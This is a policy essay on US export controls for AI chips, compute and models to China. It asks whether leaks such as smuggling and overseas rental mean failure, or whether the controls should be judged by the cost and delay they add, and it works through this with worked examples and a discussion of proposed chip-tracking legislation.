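# Cost and delay versus leak-proof denial as the aim of AI export controls

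## AI export controls and two standards for judging them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced artificial intelligence. The controls first covered specialised chips and the machines that make them. The United States has since extended them to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad and, in June 2026, to two finished AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the rules and the licences.

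Restricted chips still reach China. In early November 2026, Downing (2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a server built on Nvidia's B300 chip, which US law bars from sale to China, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. By 3 December, 方 (2026) was reporting $3 million in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, citing the South China Morning Post. The same server's factory price in the United States is about $550,000, according to *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志).

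Readers can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the ban is working, because they judge export controls by different standards. One may conclude that the ban has failed, since a buyer with enough money can still get the chips. Another may conclude that it is working, since that buyer pays more than five times the American price, has to deal with smugglers, and may not get the chips at all. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out and that customers who wanted stock immediately had to take older chips.

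### Chips, compute and model weights

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first designed them to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explains that they became the standard equipment for AI because they can process very large amounts of data. A server is a computer that houses several GPUs with memory and network links. A B300 server holds eight, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A data centre connects hundreds or thousands of servers so that they can work on one task.

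Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ so much, analysts often add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about a sixth of the power of the H200. The H200 matches the H100 in raw processing speed, so six H20s equal roughly one H100-equivalent. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and networking, and a chip that waits for data does less work than its rated speed implies.

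A trained model consists of its model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the file of weights can run copies of the model. Training finds good values for those numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed. Then 10,000 H100s need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time if the work divides cleanly. Running the trained model also takes compute for every answer, so the stock of chips limits how many people or automated agents a developer can serve at once.

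Compute is easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, a government can exclude a buyer from the chip market, and anyone can measure compute by counting operations. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, withhold and measure.

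### What the controls cover in December 2026

Chip sales are the oldest target. The 2022 rules restricted a chip if it exceeded both a score for processing power and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed two chips, the A800 and the H800, to stay under the data limit. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how BIS responded in October 2023. The agency dropped the data-speed test, lowered the score at which a chip could be controlled from 4,800 to 1,600, and extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to block resale through them.

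US law still bars Nvidia's most advanced families, Blackwell (which includes the B300) and Rubin, from China. The older H200 has been open to licensing since 13 January 2026, when BIS began deciding applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Tang and Tran, total shipments to China may not exceed half of shipments to American users, the buyer must disclose who will use the chips remotely, and the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. Small shipments had begun by September 2026, as Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. Beijing also limits the trade by approving imports selectively, and has reportedly made some approvals depend on purchases of Chinese-made chips.

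A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so the 2022 rules also covered chipmaking machines, their components and chip-design software. These controls have leaked too. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre limit in the controls. It used older equipment, making several passes where the newest machines need one. The 2024 rules targeted that technique. They also banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, and claimed authority over equipment made abroad with American technology. BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign firms that suppliers need a licence to serve. By the end of 2024 the Netherlands and Japan, which are home to leading toolmakers, had adopted equivalent restrictions. In November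 2026 BIS tightened a related rule on contract chip factories, which now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip.

Rented compute was for years the largest legal gap in the controls. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet without the exporter breaking any rule, because the law controlled where chips went but put few limits on who used them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, as described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means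 more than 12 million points on BIS's processing scale, counted across linked data centres. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

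The new rule still works through hardware, since BIS licenses the movement of the chip and any later change in its use. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring the cloud service itself under export-control law, had passed the House of Representatives by February 2026 and was before Congress.

Some of the restraints on Chinese customers are only Nvidia's own policy. Before the November rule, the company had set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. It has since reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). It also refuses service and technical support for B300 systems found where they should not be. Nvidia can relax any of these measures on its own, so they are a weaker guarantee than a rule, though their effect on Chinese customers may be much the same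 while they last.

Model weights currently have no dedicated export control. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted the category for weights.

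The general legal authority survived, and the government used it within about a year. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to the AI company Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised model, and the more widely used one returned to international customers on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports lawyers' view that this was the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The episode shows that Washington can restrict a model by letter, at short notice and without published criteria, but it did not create a general licensing rule for models.

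A model's outputs are harder still to control. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which it can collect through an ordinary account. The US government has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Distillation is not in itself illegal, as Reuters reported in November 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid it for building competing products, so here too the restriction is largely company policy.

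Controls on people are the narrowest. At the end of 2024, the rules barred "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) from helping to make, sell, install or service restricted chipmaking equipment for China's advanced factories, even if the equipment was made outside the United States. Export-control law does not cover published research. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic briefly went much further by covering foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff, until the second letter exempted them.

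BIS enforces the legal rules, and the Department of Justice can prosecute people who evade them. Exporters do much of the daily work, since they must check their customers and look for warning signs that a shipment will end up somewhere else. Ansari points out that the controls presuppose that someone can verify who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but the rules themselves provide none of these abilities. Tang and Tran similarly worry that American officials can do little to check where licensed H200s go once they are inside China.

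### The denial standard and the cost standard

Some leakage is built into AI export controls, and how much it matters depends on the standard used to judge them. Under the denial standard, a set of controls fails if any usable route to the capability stays open, whether smuggling, overseas rental, legal purchase, domestic production or copying a model. The cost standard judges the controls by how much money, time and risk they add for a rival, compared with having no controls.

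The denial standard depends heavily on what "usable" means. One smuggled server can run some models but is far too little to train a leading one, so anyone applying the standard has to specify what the buyer wants the chips for. The cost standard is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with a China without controls, which nobody can observe. The American price of a server gives a rough baseline for measuring the added cost, but there is no similarly convenient baseline for the delay.

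The two standards often lead to the same judgment. The controls would fail both if smuggled B300s sold in Shenzhen at the American price, in any quantity and at no risk, and would pass both if no Chinese firm could get advanced compute at any price. The disagreement is over the wide range of cases in between, where Chinese firms can get advanced compute but it is expensive.

People also confuse the standards with the aims of the policy, of which there are at least three. A government can try to stop a rival from getting a capability at all, or at least within the period that matters. It can try to slow the rival so that it gets the capability later. Or it can accept that the rival has the capability and try to limit how much of it the rival can use. Suppose the developer in the training run above has 5,000 chips instead of 10,000. The run takes about 580 days instead of 290, and when it ends,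 the same 5,000 chips can serve only about half as many users. The cut delays the capability and limits its scale but does not stop the developer from getting it. A denial test is suited to judging whether a capability was stopped, but is little help in judging delay or scale. A cost test can show real gains in delay or scale but fail to detect that the rival now has the one capability a government most feared.

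American policy contains traces of all three. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, which is a goal of slowing the rival relative to the United States. The cap on H200 shipments, at half the American volume, limits scale. BIS (2026) used the language of denial when it announced the November 2026 rule, saying the purpose was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centres in third countries. In February 2026 Tang and Tran found that Washington had still not settled whether to cap Chinese capability, slow it or merely shape the conditions of its development, and had not decided how to measure success.

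## The case for counting any open route as failure

The denial standard rests on the rival's freedom to choose how it gets compute. A Chinese developer will take whichever route is easiest, and if that route provides enough compute, it doesn't matter how hard the others are.

Suppose controls have raised the cost of smuggled compute to five times the American price, Chinese-made compute to three times and rented compute to one and a half times. The developer therefore rents. If Washington then doubles the cost of smuggling, the developer still pays one and a half times the American price. Making rental more expensive would raise the developer's costs, but only until renting costs more than Chinese-made compute. This is the weakest-link criticism, which holds that a set of controls is only as effective as its weakest part, so strengthening any other part is wasted effort.

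### From public goods to export controls

The weakest-link idea comes from economics. Economists had usually measured a public good, meaning something a whole community shares, by adding up individual contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that sometimes the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, or X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). For example, if each person looks after one link of a chain, any one of them can ruin the whole chain by neglecting their link.

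Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the weakest-link model to security. In this model, a city wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point. Varian finds that the participant who gains least from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and that the system becomes less reliable as more participants join. Export controls depend on many participants, including officials in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and every reseller that handles a server, and some of them gain little from keeping chips out of China.

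The weakest-link formula fits export controls only if the routes are interchangeable and the easiest one can supply everything the rival wants. Suppose the developer in the example needs 100,000 chips' worth of compute but can rent only 20,000 and buy only 30,000 from Chinese factories. It has to smuggle the other 50,000, and its average cost is 3.7 times the American price. The formula describes this developer badly, because doubling the cost of smuggling raises its average to 6.2 times the American price even though rental is as open as before. The formula works well for a buyer that wants only 10,000 chips' worth, which rents all of it and pays one and a half times the American price in both cases.

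Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* includes a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce an ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the pure weakest link. Other weights can describe cases in between, such as controls on a large buyer.

The formula also fails when a single route has several obstacles in sequence. A smuggler may have to forge end-user papers, get past an inspection and then find someone to run the servers without Nvidia's support. These difficulties add up, and a lax inspector does not make it any easier to run the servers without support.

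Varian also considers an attacker who weighs the cost of effort against the benefit of success. If the attacker's ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's, the attacker gives up, and the defender only needs to do enough to keep the attacker from trying. A wall with a low point can therefore still hold if that point is high enough to deter this particular attacker.

### Opposite conclusions from the same leaks

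People with opposite views on chip exports often share the denial standard. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called export control "a failure" in May 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. Huang had an obvious interest, since a new licence requirement had just led Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion of inventory. Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, made a similar case from outside the industry in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*.

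*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites smuggling, Huawei's 2023 phone and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite the controls. But the comment describes the policy's aim as slowing China down, and it acknowledges that controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's release shows that the controls did not stop the company, but it does not show whether they slowed it.

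The comment itself proposes adding controls on large training runs, on the queries people can send to models and on cloud access, because evading all of them would take more effort and resources. That argument relies on raising the cost of evasion, and it works only if a rival has to get past every control. A group running a freely downloadable model on smuggled chips would not face the controls on queries or cloud access.

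Advocates of strict control conclude from the same leaks that the government must close every gap. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", then locked and the key thrown away (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

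Both sides draw on two criminal cases from March 2026. In the larger one, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send Super Micro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, adds that the accused allegedly faked documents and set out dummy equipment for auditors to inspect. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

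The other case involves Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom prosecutors accuse of using false buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for about $170 million in 2023. Kozlowskyj treats both cases as proof that export restrictions do not stop Chinese buyers from obtaining American hardware. The second is poor evidence for that because, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, a company's compliance checks blocked the order, and a further order for 500 servers also failed. Gerut also describes a Florida case in which 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China but law enforcement disrupted two other attempted shipments.

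A list of prosecutions is a poor guide to the volume of smuggling, because it covers only the schemes that investigators found and can grow when Congress gives BIS more money for enforcement, as it recently did. But showing that controls fail the denial standard doesn't require an estimate of volume. One delivery large enough to be useful is sufficient, and the Super Micro allegations, if true, would easily meet that test. At $227,000 a server, the average in the failed 2023 order, $2.5 billion buys about 88,000 chips in eight-chip servers. At the B300 server's US price of $550,000, it buys about 36,000.

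Investigators also tend to discover violations late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, describes several prosecutions, including the October 2026 arrest of a California server dealer over more than $300 million of equipment. In each case, investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

### The Chip Security Act

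The Chip Security Act is Congress's main answer to late detection. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after Liaw's arrest, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor. Huizenga's office argues in the release that the bill is needed because smuggling continues despite existing controls. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips sent abroad have a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted.

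The mechanism for verifying a chip's location could be an inspection, a company's attestation or a "ping", in which the chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill was still pending on 3 December 2026, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)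 reported that Congress might add it and related measures to the annual defence bill.

Some supporters describe the bill both as denying access and as making it more difficult. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee release, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power" and for making American technology "harder to steal". The bill calls for reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable".

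Critics who want every gap closed find the Chip Security Act too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text allows "periodic" inspections, when only random or very short-notice ones would stop an operator from moving equipment before the inspectors arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro allegations suggest this worry is realistic. But even flawless tracking would address only one route and would do nothing about Chinese-made chips or distillation.

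### How many chips a dangerous use needs

The denial standard is most persuasive when the feared use requires few chips. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met any American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. A military laboratory or a single secret project might need only a few thousand chips. Two thousand B300s fill 250 servers, which would cost about $750 million at the black-market price of $3 million per server, compared with roughly $140 million in the United States. The extra $600 million could bankrupt a start-up, but a government that thought the project vital could pay it. In that case, the controls would have raised the cost fivefold without stopping the project.

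Whether a few thousand chips are enough depends on the task. Running an existing model takes very few. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can store such a model and two ordinary servers can run it. A military that wants to analyse documents or plan operations with a model it already has could do a good deal of that work with a few hundred chips.

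Training is much more demanding. A run of 10²⁴ operations is enough to train a capable specialised model, and 2,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish it in about two weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them four years. The 400 A100s in the Florida case, each about a third as fast as an H100, would need about 60 years for the larger run. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

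Serving a whole population can take even more chips. If a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment it processes, and 500 million people each use 20,000 fragments a day, the service must perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Chips usually run less efficiently when answering questions than in training. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the service would need about 230,000 chips. The small-quantity argument is therefore sound for running a model and for modest training projects, but not for training a leading model quickly or spreading AI through an economy.

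Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years at the slowest of these rates, or about 1,700 in one year at the fastest. A dangerous capability that takes more chips than smugglers can get now may therefore come within their reach later, even as the leading models keep needing more chips.

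The argument also creates a problem for the strict camp. If the Chinese military needs only a few thousand chips, Chinese factories may be able to supply them, and in that case stopping every smuggler would not deny the military what it needs. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had argued in its licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. In May 2026 he said that China's supply for national security purposes was "more than ample", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Huang wants to sell chips in China, so his word is weak evidence. But a few thousand chips is a small number for a country that has been making 7-nanometre processors since 2023.

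### When one more possessor is the harm

Nonproliferation policy offers a different reason for denial. Governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because each new possessor adds danger, however few weapons it has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, applies this reasoning to AI. The paper calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by knowing where the chips are and keeping them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

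They have a separate plan for China. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. Such a threat works on a government that has a lot to lose and behaves predictably. Terrorists may not meet either condition, so the strategy relies on limiting what they can do. One group that used AI to build a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe even if a thousand other groups had failed to get the chips.

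They argue for controlling chips in particular on the grounds that compute largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests, and compare this to the effect of the quantity of fissile material on a bomb's yield. The comparison is weaker on thresholds. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum mass of material, so inspectors know roughly how much can go missing before someone could build one, whereas test scores rise gradually with compute, and there is no obvious number of chips below which a group is harmless.

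Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that name each chip's recipient, notice of every resale, visits by inspectors and cameras that reveal tampering. Yet they expect these measures to "raise the cost of covert transfers and limit the spread of advanced compute", which is the language of the cost standard. A high enough cost amounts to denial for a poor buyer, as it does for Varian's discouraged attacker. A terrorist group with $5 million, for example, cannot buy two B300 servers at December's black-market price. That price would not stop a government with a large budget, and the paper's own example of enforcement involves a facility in Singapore that secretly sends its chips on to China, where many buyers can pay.

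An international halt to dangerous AI development would call for denial even among great powers. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour such a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction by default. If they are right about the danger, one secret project could cause the disaster the halt was meant to prevent, even if everyone else complied. Barnett's later paper therefore counts the absolute number of untracked chips. Inspectors might account for 99 per cent of the world's chips and still fail if the missing 1 per cent were enough for one large training run.

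That is still a more lenient test than counting every missing chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that acquiring chips outside an agreement becomes easier as the number required falls, but that tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size. It proposes tracking each new chip from the factory onwards and halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The United States has no such power over factories in China.

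### Conditions for using the denial standard

Controls deny a use to a particular buyer if the buyer cannot get enough chips for it by a given date, through all open routes combined and at a price it is willing to pay. This is the right test if nearly all the harm comes from having enough chips, so that a buyer with slightly too few can do little damage and a delay beyond the chosen date has little value. The test fits a terrorist group's attempt to build a biological weapon. It also fits a secret training run during a halt, if supporters of a halt are right about the danger.

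Counting any open route as failure is a stricter standard than aiming for cost and delay, and it is right only if a buyer needs so few chips that even the narrowest route can supply them. That can be true of a buyer who wants to run a dangerous model that someone has already released or stolen, since sixteen chips may be enough. But no export control could reliably keep sixteen chips from a determined buyer, and a government that feared this use would do better to protect the model weights.

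Competition between the United States and China mostly does not meet these conditions. A Chinese company can do more with every chip it adds, so closing one route is worthwhile even if others stay open.

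## The case for counting added money, time and risk

The value of closing a route depends on how much money, time and risk it adds for a rival. Many defenders of the controls make this argument and concede from the start that the controls leak. One example is *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. FDD argues that the United States built the controls to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress at the frontier of AI, and that the aim is "not a perfect seal".

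Two analysts take a similar view in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, which also includes critics' views. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, says the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security thinks the controls are effective despite today's smuggling, because they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development. Sanders also believes the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it wanted to, so a person can judge the controls by the money, time and risk they add and still take smuggling seriously.

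In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald (2026) examine ten ways of checking where exported chips are, who has them and what they are being used for. They conclude that every method can be evaded, but that each imposes some cost and friction on smugglers, and that these compound when officials use several methods together.

The cost standard predates the leaks it is now used to explain. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rules, Jake Sullivan said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and over time degrade their battlefield capabilities. *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld's law journal article criticizing the policy, opens with that speech.

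### Passwords, safes and defence planning

Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists have compared the effort needed to get past a safeguard, which they call its "work factor", with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Trying them all takes about 26 days for someone who types a guess every five seconds, and less than half a second for a computer that tests a million a second. The comparison is unreliable when the attacker can look for a programming error instead of guessing, because nobody can calculate in advance how long that search will take. Smuggling has the same problem, since one corrupt manager may open a route that looked very expensive the day before.

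The US government rates its security cabinets by how long they resist a break-in. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Navy web page, a "Class 5" cabinet resists 20 hours of work by someone trying to leave no trace, but only 10 minutes by someone willing to break it open. Those 10 minutes are enough if a guard arrives in five, but of little use if the building is empty all weekend. Secrecy can also add a lot of time to the job, in this case making it 120 times as long.

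Cost-imposing strategy, a concept from defence planning, is a closer parallel to the cost standard. Mahnken's *Small States Have Options Too* (2016) describes it as an attempt to convince a rival's leaders that continued competition is too expensive and that accommodation would suit them better. Cold War examples include stealth aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. A strategy of denial is instead meant to convince those leaders that they cannot achieve their aim. Ekman's *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* adds that the response should create a "hardship differential" in favour of the country that began the strategy, so hurting both sides equally would not count.

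AI export controls only partly fit this tradition. The strategist Mahnken describes wants the rival to change course, but China's leaders show no sign of giving up on advanced AI. Under the cost standard, the controls can succeed without changing anyone's mind if they make China's effort smaller or later than it would have been.

### Three routes with prices and ceilings

Suppose a rival wants 100,000 chips, which would cost 1 unit each without controls. With controls, it has three routes:

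- It can rent up to 60,000 chips' worth of compute overseas at 1.2 each.
- It can smuggle up to 20,000 chips at 2 each.
- It can buy any number of domestic chips at 3 per unit of equal performance.

A sensible buyer uses all the capacity of the cheapest route before moving to the next cheapest. In thousands, this buyer pays 72 for rental, 40 for smuggled chips and 60 for the last 20,000 chips from domestic factories, for a total of 172, compared with 100 without controls.

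If Washington closes rental, the rival still smuggles 20,000 chips but has to buy 80,000 domestic ones, and the total rises to 280. If Washington closes smuggling instead, the rival replaces only 20,000 chips and the total rises to 192. The table also shows how many chips the rival could get with only 100 to spend.

| Situation | Cost of 100,000 chips (thousands of units) | Chips for a budget of 100 |
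|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 100,000 |
| All three routes open | 172 | 74,000 |
| Smuggling closed | 192 | 69,000 |
| Rental closed | 280 | 40,000 |
| Smuggling and rental closed | 300 | 33,000 |
| An extra route with no ceiling at 1.1 | 110 | 91,000 |

Closing a route adds a cost equal to the number of chips it supplied multiplied by how much more each replacement chip costs. That is 60 × (3 − 1.2) = 108 for rental and 20 × (3 − 2) = 20 for smuggling. Closing the rental market therefore adds more than five times as much cost as stopping smuggling, even though smuggling is the most obviously criminal route.

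The value of each barrier also depends on which others are in place. Suppose tighter controls on chipmaking machines raise the price of domestic chips from 3 to 4. With every route open, the rival buys only 20,000 domestic chips, so the increase adds 20 to its bill. If the rental route is closed, the same measure adds 80.

The weakest-link criticism is right in the case shown in the last row of the table. If one route can supply any number of chips at 1.1 each, the rival buys all of them there and pays 110. Closing rental or arresting every smuggler would not raise that total. The criticism is weak only where the open routes are limited in capacity, slow or expensive.

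Huawei has already had something close to a cheap, wide route around the controls. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, it used shell companies to deceive TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, into making about 2 million chiplets (the pieces of silicon that go into a processor) for its Ascend AI chips. TSMC presumably charged about its usual price, since the shell companies were meant to look like ordinary customers. While this lasted, keeping advanced machines out of Chinese factories did much less to raise the cost of a Huawei chip. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

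The total allowed under a quota can also grow. Nvidia used to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of each cloud partner's business, but every new partner raised the total that Chinese firms could rent. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three pathways for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. It found a "sustained and adaptive" Chinese ability to get them.

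Adaptation reduces the gain from closing a route but need not eliminate it. Suppose smugglers respond to the end of rental by expanding from 20,000 chips to 50,000 at the same price. The rival then pays 250 instead of 280, still far more than the 172 it paid before. Even if smugglers could supply all 100,000 chips at 2 each, it would pay 200. The closure would backfire only if the smugglers' larger networks also made their chips much cheaper. At 1.5 each with no ceiling on supply, the rival would pay 150 and be better off than before the closure.

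If domestic supply is also limited, a rival eventually cannot get more chips by spending more. A rival that can rent at most 60,000 chips, smuggle 20,000 and buy 10,000 at home cannot get 100,000 at any price.

### How frictions compound

Avellar and Grunewald recommend random return requests, among other methods. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has secretly sent a tenth of its chips to China. A single request has only a 10 per cent chance of naming a missing chip, but 20 requests have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of naming at least one. The operator can lower the odds of being caught by diverting fewer chips, which would reduce the supply to China, or by sending in replicas with copied serial numbers, which would add expense.

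Different kinds of checks can compound in the same way. Suppose an illegal order has to pass three independent checks, each of which misses 70 per cent of such orders. Only 34 per cent of illegal orders would get through all three. A smuggler who loses the goods whenever an order is caught would have to buy almost three chips for every one delivered.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the checks are independent. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm when the inspectors came. People who control the paperwork, the building and who meets the inspectors can beat several checks with one conspiracy. If passing one of the three checks meant passing them all, 70 per cent of illegal orders would still get through. Avellar and Grunewald admit that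 most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips.

Measuring a chip's location by signal delay depends less on what a host chooses to show a visitor. A smuggler might still use very fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over the computers that send the signals. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they cannot respond until someone installs them. It is cheap, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the network. Even the upper figures add up to less than the premium on six smuggled B300 servers at December's price.

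### Delay, unreliable supply and prosecution

A rival can often choose between spending more money and waiting longer. Suppose the ceilings in the example reset each year. A rival that wants all 100,000 chips this year pays 172, while one willing to wait rents 60,000 this year and 40,000 next year, and pays 120. The second rival's delay does not show up in black-market prices, so a study of those prices alone would miss much of the controls' effect on it.

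Late deliveries also delay training. The run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier takes 10,000 H100s about 290 days. If half the chips arrive six months late, the developer can start with the other half and finish after about 380 days. If it has to wait for the full cluster, it finishes after about 470 days.

FDD argues that smuggled hardware comes in small, irregular batches that rarely match each other. Mismatched chips slow down training because they have to exchange results constantly, and the fast ones often wait for the slow ones. But FDD goes too far in claiming that black markets cannot provide the steady, large-volume supply that training requires. The Super Micro allegations alone involve tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That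 is about a quarter of the compute that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

Smuggled servers come without a warranty, but replacing broken chips may not add much cost. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would need 45 spares a year. Newer servers that have passed through several warehouses may well fail more often. Losing software updates and expert help could cost more than the broken chips, though FDD gives no figure for this.

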